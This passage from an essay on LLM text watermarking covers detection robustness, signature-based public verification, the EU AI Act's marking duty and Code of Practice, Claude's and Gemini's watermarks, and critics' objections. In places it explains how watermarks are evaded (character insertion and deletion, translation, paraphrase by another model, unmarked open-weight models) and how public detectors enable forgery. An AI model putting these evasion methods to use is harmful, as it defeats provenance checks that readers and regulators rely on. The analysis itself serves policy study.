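Delbianco and colleagues calculate how much of the signal survives if an editor replaces each token independently with probability *d*. With a window of *h* preceding tokens, the surviving share is (1 − *d*)^(*h*+1). For a four-token window and 10% of tokens replaced, about 59% of the signal survives (0.9⁵).

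A detector would then need nearly three times as much text, because it doesn't know which scores the editor has spoiled. Those scores stay in the average as noise, so the length required grows with the inverse square of the surviving share (1/0.59², or about 2.9). A company that used the simple inverse instead (1/0.59, or about 1.7) could seriously overstate what its watermark can withstand. In a simulation with 4,000 scored tokens, that mistake gave a limit of 36% of tokens replaced, when the true limit was 20%.

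In the same simulation, with 10% of tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 90% at 3,200. Delbianco and colleagues had it report "inconclusive" when the evidence was weak, which it did for about two thirds of the marked 200-token texts. When they calibrated the detector on unedited texts and then tested it on marked texts with 15% of tokens replaced, it wrongly reported no support for a watermark in at least 80% of them.

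The simulation used a single round and artificial word probabilities, so its percentages don't apply to Gemini or Claude. Real edits are also less evenly spread than the simulated ones, and changes concentrated in one paragraph will spoil fewer scores than the same number scattered across two.

A shorter window would help the watermark survive editing. With one preceding token instead of four, 81% of the signal would remain after the same editing, and the detector would need only about one and a half times as much text. But a shorter window also makes it easier for outsiders to learn the pattern from samples and imitate it, as Souverain (2025) explains in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*. Nobody can guarantee that a watermark will survive every rewriting, whatever the window length.

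### Who can read it?

SynthID-Text meets two of the four requirements of 2022. It is unobtrusive, and it withstands light editing if the text is long enough. But it is not easy to find and cannot be read without a key, so readers depend on Google to tell them whether a text is watermarked. Aaronson writes that Google has been "stingy" with access to its detector, which is of little help to his many colleagues who want to know whether students are using AI to cheat. Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026, but the company will still run the test itself.

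Access would not fully restore the human-machine distinction either. Anthropic's key can show only that Claude was probably involved, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If the detector finds no watermark, the author may be human, but the text may also be too short for detection or come from another company's model.

Publishing the key would let anyone check for the mark, but it would also let anyone forge it, as with the letter code. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) look for a way to allow public checking without forgery. They give two good reasons not to leave checking to the company. Someone who wants to know whether a machine summarised their medical records may not want to send the company the summary. And a court deciding whether a company's model produced some harmful text can hardly rely on that company's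 word.

Their solution uses a digital signature, which requires a private key to create but only a public key to verify. The model first writes a short passage as usual. The software converts the passage into a number and signs it with the private key, which produces a string of ones and zeros. It hides the string in the text that follows, one digit per block of tokens. A hash function turns each block into a 0 or a 1, and the software redraws the block until the hash gives the right digit. Anyone can read off the digits and verify the signature with the public key. A forger without the private key can only copy passages that are already signed.

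The method is vulnerable to editing. The detector needs an unbroken stretch of text long enough to hold the passage and its signature, so changes spread throughout a document can prevent detection. Unlike an ordinary watermark, which weakens gradually, a signature either verifies or doesn't. Error correction helps with blocks in which the model had too little choice to produce the right digit, but it doesn't make the method robust to general editing. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, conclude that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

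Other researchers keep the key secret but try to make the company's answer trustworthy. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the company prove that it ran its detector properly without revealing the key. The system in *VOW* (2026) also hides the text from the company. It detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. Its result is good evidence of origin only if the company has used the key solely where it said it would and nobody has used the detector's answers to construct a text that passes. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, which lets anyone run the test, from public verifiability, which also prevents them from creating valid marks.

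Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, propose a compromise in which two keys each control about half of the tokens and the company publishes a detector for only one of them. Someone who uses the public detector to forge a watermark will strengthen the public half but not the private half, and the company can detect the imbalance. In their tests, the strongest forgeries passed the watermark detector on almost every text, but the imbalance check caught most of them. Readers could run the first test themselves but would still need the company to check for forgery.

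Souverain, who works at CEA and thanks Grinbaum for his insights, compared the main types of watermark with the four qualities that European law asks for: reliability, interoperability, effectiveness and robustness. He found that none had all four. He too judged marks made by replacing characters or words easy to remove. Methods that alter the choice of tokens must trade resistance to editing against resistance to imitation. He was most hopeful about building the watermark into a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, although further training can weaken such a mark.

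Souverain based his ratings on published research and ran no tests of his own. He imagines a detector that a teacher could use on text from any company's model, but he found almost no research on how to make different watermarks work together. He therefore left interoperability unrated, which meant that no method could be rated as having all four qualities.

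## How did text watermarking become a legal duty, and what do its critics say?

In June 2023, nine months after the paper appeared, the French advisory body CNPEN (the national pilot committee for digital ethics) asked for a law on watermarks. A minister had asked the committee that February to examine generative AI, and Grinbaum was a co-rapporteur for its reply, Opinion 7.

CNPEN's 2023 opinion, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative*, repeats much of the 2022 reasoning about asemantic text, projection and the need to know whether anyone can answer for the words. In recommendation C6, CNPEN asks the designers of large models to add a watermark that lets users tell machine text from human text, as far as is reasonably possible. In recommendation G4, it asks for a regulation that makes this compulsory.

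CNPEN, however, describes a different watermark from Grinbaum and Adomaitis's. Its watermark is statistical, a regularity in the model's choice of tokens, and it cites Grinbaum and Adomaitis in the same footnote as Aaronson and Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It omits the letter code and the explicit demand for a mark that people can read without a key. Instead, it asks for interoperable marks, so that checking software doesn't depend on the details of one company's model. CNPEN admits that interoperability is hard to combine with resistance to attack and that nobody can guarantee a watermark will work, but it still considers watermarks a necessary step for ethical reasons.

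Recommendation C2 is in slight tension with the watermarking recommendation. It warns designers not to alter generated language more than necessary, particularly for regulatory or ideological reasons. CNPEN was worried about excessive filtering, but a compulsory watermark also changes language for a regulatory reason. The two recommendations are compatible only if the watermark changes the language very little.

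### From the opinion to the AI Act

Grinbaum discussed the coming law in February 2024, in Le Meur's interview *IA : les filigranes au service de l'intégrité scientifique* (2024) for the French office for research integrity. He had helped revise the European code of conduct for researchers, which now treats hiding the use of AI as unacceptable practice. He said such rules were weak because nobody could verify what researchers declared. Watermarks would make verification possible, he said, and he expected them to become compulsory in 2025.

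He also admitted that no watermark is unbreakable. He predicted that some people would build models to find and delete the marks. He wanted sanctions against those models and thought this would be a job for the European Union's new AI Office.

The public documents do not fully support Grinbaum's and Souverain's accounts of how the paper and Opinion 7 influenced the law. In the interview, Grinbaum said that research on watermarks began in autumn 2022, with a footnote to his own paper, and that a year later the G7 countries agreed to make them obligatory. Souverain, his colleague at CEA, credits Opinion 7 with first proposing the idea. However, the G7's code of conduct of October 2023 is voluntary, and mentions watermarking only as one example of a way to identify AI-generated content.

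CNPEN wrote that it wanted to contribute to the legislative debate on the AI Act, but the European Parliament had already voted on its version earlier that month. Negotiations continued until December, so the opinion could still have had an effect. Lawmakers could equally have taken the idea from Aaronson or Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whose work was public by then. Without drafting records that mention the paper or the opinion, we can safely say only that both came early and asked for something close to what became law.

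### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Companies can choose the technique, and the Act's recitals list watermarks, metadata and logs among the options. But plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is the obvious way to comply.

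The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". In guidelines of 20 July 2026, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission (2026) explains that a company need not use a technique that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. The company can't use its own lack of money or skill as an excuse, because feasibility doesn't depend on the individual company. The feasibility limit is especially important for text, since Souverain found no watermark with all four qualities. In effect, the law requires the best watermark currently practicable, even though it may not work very well.

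The Act also exempts AI systems when they help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gave them. The European Commission interprets this to include grammar correction, light polishing and translation, but not summaries or rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text. The guidelines also exempt source code and very short outputs such as captions.

Under the Act, two of the cases from the 2022 argument come out much as Grinbaum and Adomaitis might have wished. A student who has a model write an essay doesn't have to tell anyone, because the Act's rules for users exempt personal, non-professional use. The company behind the model must still mark the essay, even if the student doesn't disclose the model's role. A newspaper must visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial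 responsibility for it.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, later than Grinbaum had expected. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so the transition is now over. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower amount is the limit.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, rely on visible labels for text and on metadata in files. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires hidden disclosures in images, video and audio but does not cover text.

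### The Code of Practice

The details for text are in a voluntary code that six independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. A PDF or Word document can have both. Free-form text, meaning a bare string of characters, needs only the watermark, which companies must apply if the text is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

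Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks may be less reliable at this length, and tests by Nemecek and colleagues support this. The Code requires companies to measure their error rates and show that they are low, but doesn't specify how low they must be.

Companies must normally give the public a free way to check for their marks. But for free-form text, they may restrict the detector to verified experts if its results could mislead people. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups would still have access. The restriction is supposed to last only until better detectors become established.

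This exception makes sense because a teacher who mistakes a weak result for proof could do a student real harm. But the European Commission says Article 50(2) is meant to enable people to distinguish AI-generated content from other content. For text, those people may have to ask an institution to check for them.

The deadline for making watermark detectors interoperable is 2 February 2027. Without some common system, someone who finds an unsigned article would have to try every company's detector in turn. The Code allows several solutions:

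- a standard way of sending a query to the right detectors
- a detector that several companies share
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- another method that works comparably well

The signpost comes closest to the letter code of 2022, which would have spelled the name of the system or its maker. The detector it points to would provide the proof, so forging or deleting a signpost would matter less than forging or deleting the only mark. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), but the final version made this optional.

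By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, including 103 that signed the section on marking. The European Commission's list for that section includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

### The watermark in Claude

Anthropic's announcement drew the most attention to the new rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), Anthropic published a help article on 10 August 2026 saying that new Claude models would watermark their text, and The Register reported it the next day. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out that users would see no label and could not turn the watermark off. On 14 August, Anthropic published answers to users' questions about quality, cost and privacy.

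Although the duty is European, the watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit it to one region. It also covers more than the law requires. The Commission's guidelines exempt translation, for example, but Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, by early December the watermark covered new models and older ones going back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.

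The text detector that Anthropic promised in August is in "private preview", available only to the kinds of institution named in the Code and to some businesses that need to check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access but gives no date. Anyone can use its free file checker, but that reads signed metadata and can't detect the text watermark.

Google already watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text. OpenAI and Mistral committed to watermarking longer texts when they signed the same section of the Code, but the list of signatories doesn't show what method they use or whether they have started. Signing is a change for OpenAI, which held back its prototype for years.

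### Objections to how watermarking is done

The technology writer John Gruber objected that Claude's watermark corrupts the model's writing by steering its choice of words. But a language model already uses a random number to choose between suitable words, and the watermark changes only where that number comes from. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice.

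The comparison is fair for watermarks that don't change the model's probabilities, and tests of SynthID-Text have found no measurable loss of quality in prose. Gruber's objection is stronger against green lists, which favour some words over others, and strongest against the letter code, which could require an awkward word just to put a "g" in the right place. The objection concerns the choice of method and doesn't address whether machine text should carry a mark at all.

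The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, is more concerned about who holds the key. He argues that if only a company can test for its watermark, the company gains sweeping power to determine authorship, a very different arrangement from how people have traditionally settled it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis would presumably agree, because they wanted a mark that needed no key for much the same reason.

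The Code reduces this power somewhat. Companies must give regulators and independent researchers access to their detectors, and must provide a digitally signed record of a result on request. The record identifies the text, the detector and the time of the test, so a company can't easily deny what its detector reported. But the record doesn't show that the detector was right. A student whose university gets a positive result may not be able to repeat the test, because the company can let only institutions use the detector.

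Räz also argues that detection could work less well for some social groups than for others. If one group mostly reads factual or formulaic text, where watermarks are weaker, and another mostly reads essays and stories, the first group will find it harder to identify the machine-generated text that matters to it. The mechanism is real, but the size of the differences between actual groups is a separate question. The Code requires companies to test their detectors on texts of varying length and content, which should reveal some of the problem, but it doesn't require them to compare groups of readers.

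OpenAI raised the problem of evasion in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, a statement it updated in August 2024 to explain why it was still holding back its text watermark. It described the method as highly accurate and able to survive some paraphrasing, but easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. Someone could also ask the model to insert a special character between all the words and then delete those characters. This works because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, which change when the characters are deleted.

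Grinbaum had conceded that watermarks can be broken, which is why he wanted sanctions. The Code offers only a weak version: its signatories promise not to sell or promote tools for removing marks, but others can still do so. Even if a determined cheat can remove a watermark, it may still catch many people who never try. Another of OpenAI's reasons for waiting was the fear of losing customers to a competitor without a watermark. The law removes that reason, at least where the competitor has to comply too.

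Some competitors may not have to watermark their text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and the person who runs it also chooses the software that selects each token. That person can leave out a watermark like SynthID-Text by using software that doesn't include it. The European Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 to finished open-source systems, such as a chatbot, but not to a model published on its own. For such a model, the guidelines only encourage the developer to build in marking.

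A company that turns such a model into a product for Europeans must still mark the output, which narrows the gap. But a group that wants to flood a debate with invented citizens can run an unmarked model on its own computers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had such groups in mind when they asked how to tell machine-made political influence from human campaigning. A watermark built into the weights, the approach Souverain found most promising, would make evasion harder but not impossible.

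### Objections to the ethical case

In 2024 OpenAI also worried about people who use AI for good reasons. Its research suggested that a watermark could affect some groups more than others. For example, it might stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers. This challenges the ethical argument itself, because improving the watermark would expose more of these writers.

The exemption for standard editing partly answers this criticism. Someone who asks Claude only to correct their grammar gets back mostly their own words, and the few corrections will probably contain too little text for the detector to find a watermark. But a researcher who drafts an article in Polish and has Claude translate it will get a text that is watermarked throughout, even though the ideas and argument are entirely their own. The law doesn't require a watermark in that case, so Anthropic could reduce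 the harm by leaving it out, if it could reliably recognise a translation.

The translated article also illustrates a general difficulty with watermarks, which show that a model was involved but not who the author is. Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted people to be able to tell whether a human or a machine wrote a text, but texts are now often written by both.

In Le Meur's interview, Grinbaum gives the example of Alice, who writes a scientific article and asks ChatGPT to make the abstract more striking. He has no objection if she checks the result, changes it where necessary, takes full responsibility for it and declares the help. He would find it unacceptable if she copied the text without reading it or declaring it. Yet a watermark could appear in both abstracts, and a detector couldn't distinguish the careful use from the careless one.

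One can reply that the watermark lets the journal check Alice's declaration, which is what Grinbaum wanted it for. A positive result confirms the declaration if she made one, and gives the journal a reason to ask if she didn't. This is a sensible use, but it depends on treating the watermark as the start of an inquiry. It also means giving up part of the 2022 argument, which moved from the origin of the words to who can answer for them, because Alice can answer for every word of her abstract, including the ones ChatGPT chose.

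A last objection is that, as watermarks become common, people may assume that any text without a detected watermark is human, and they would often be wrong. Suppose half of a set of 150-word answers come from a watermarked model and the rest from people. If the detector finds 39% of the watermarked answers and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, as in the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, an answer it doesn't flag still has about a 38% chance of being machine-written. The chance would be higher if some of the other answers came from a model without a watermark.

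Better detectors would reduce this error for marked models, and a careful company can report "no mark found" rather than "human". But neither helps with text from a model that never had a watermark. Grinbaum and Adomaitis wanted people to remain able to distinguish human from machine text, which includes recognising human writing. A watermark detector can't help a student prove to a doubtful teacher that they wrote an essay without help.
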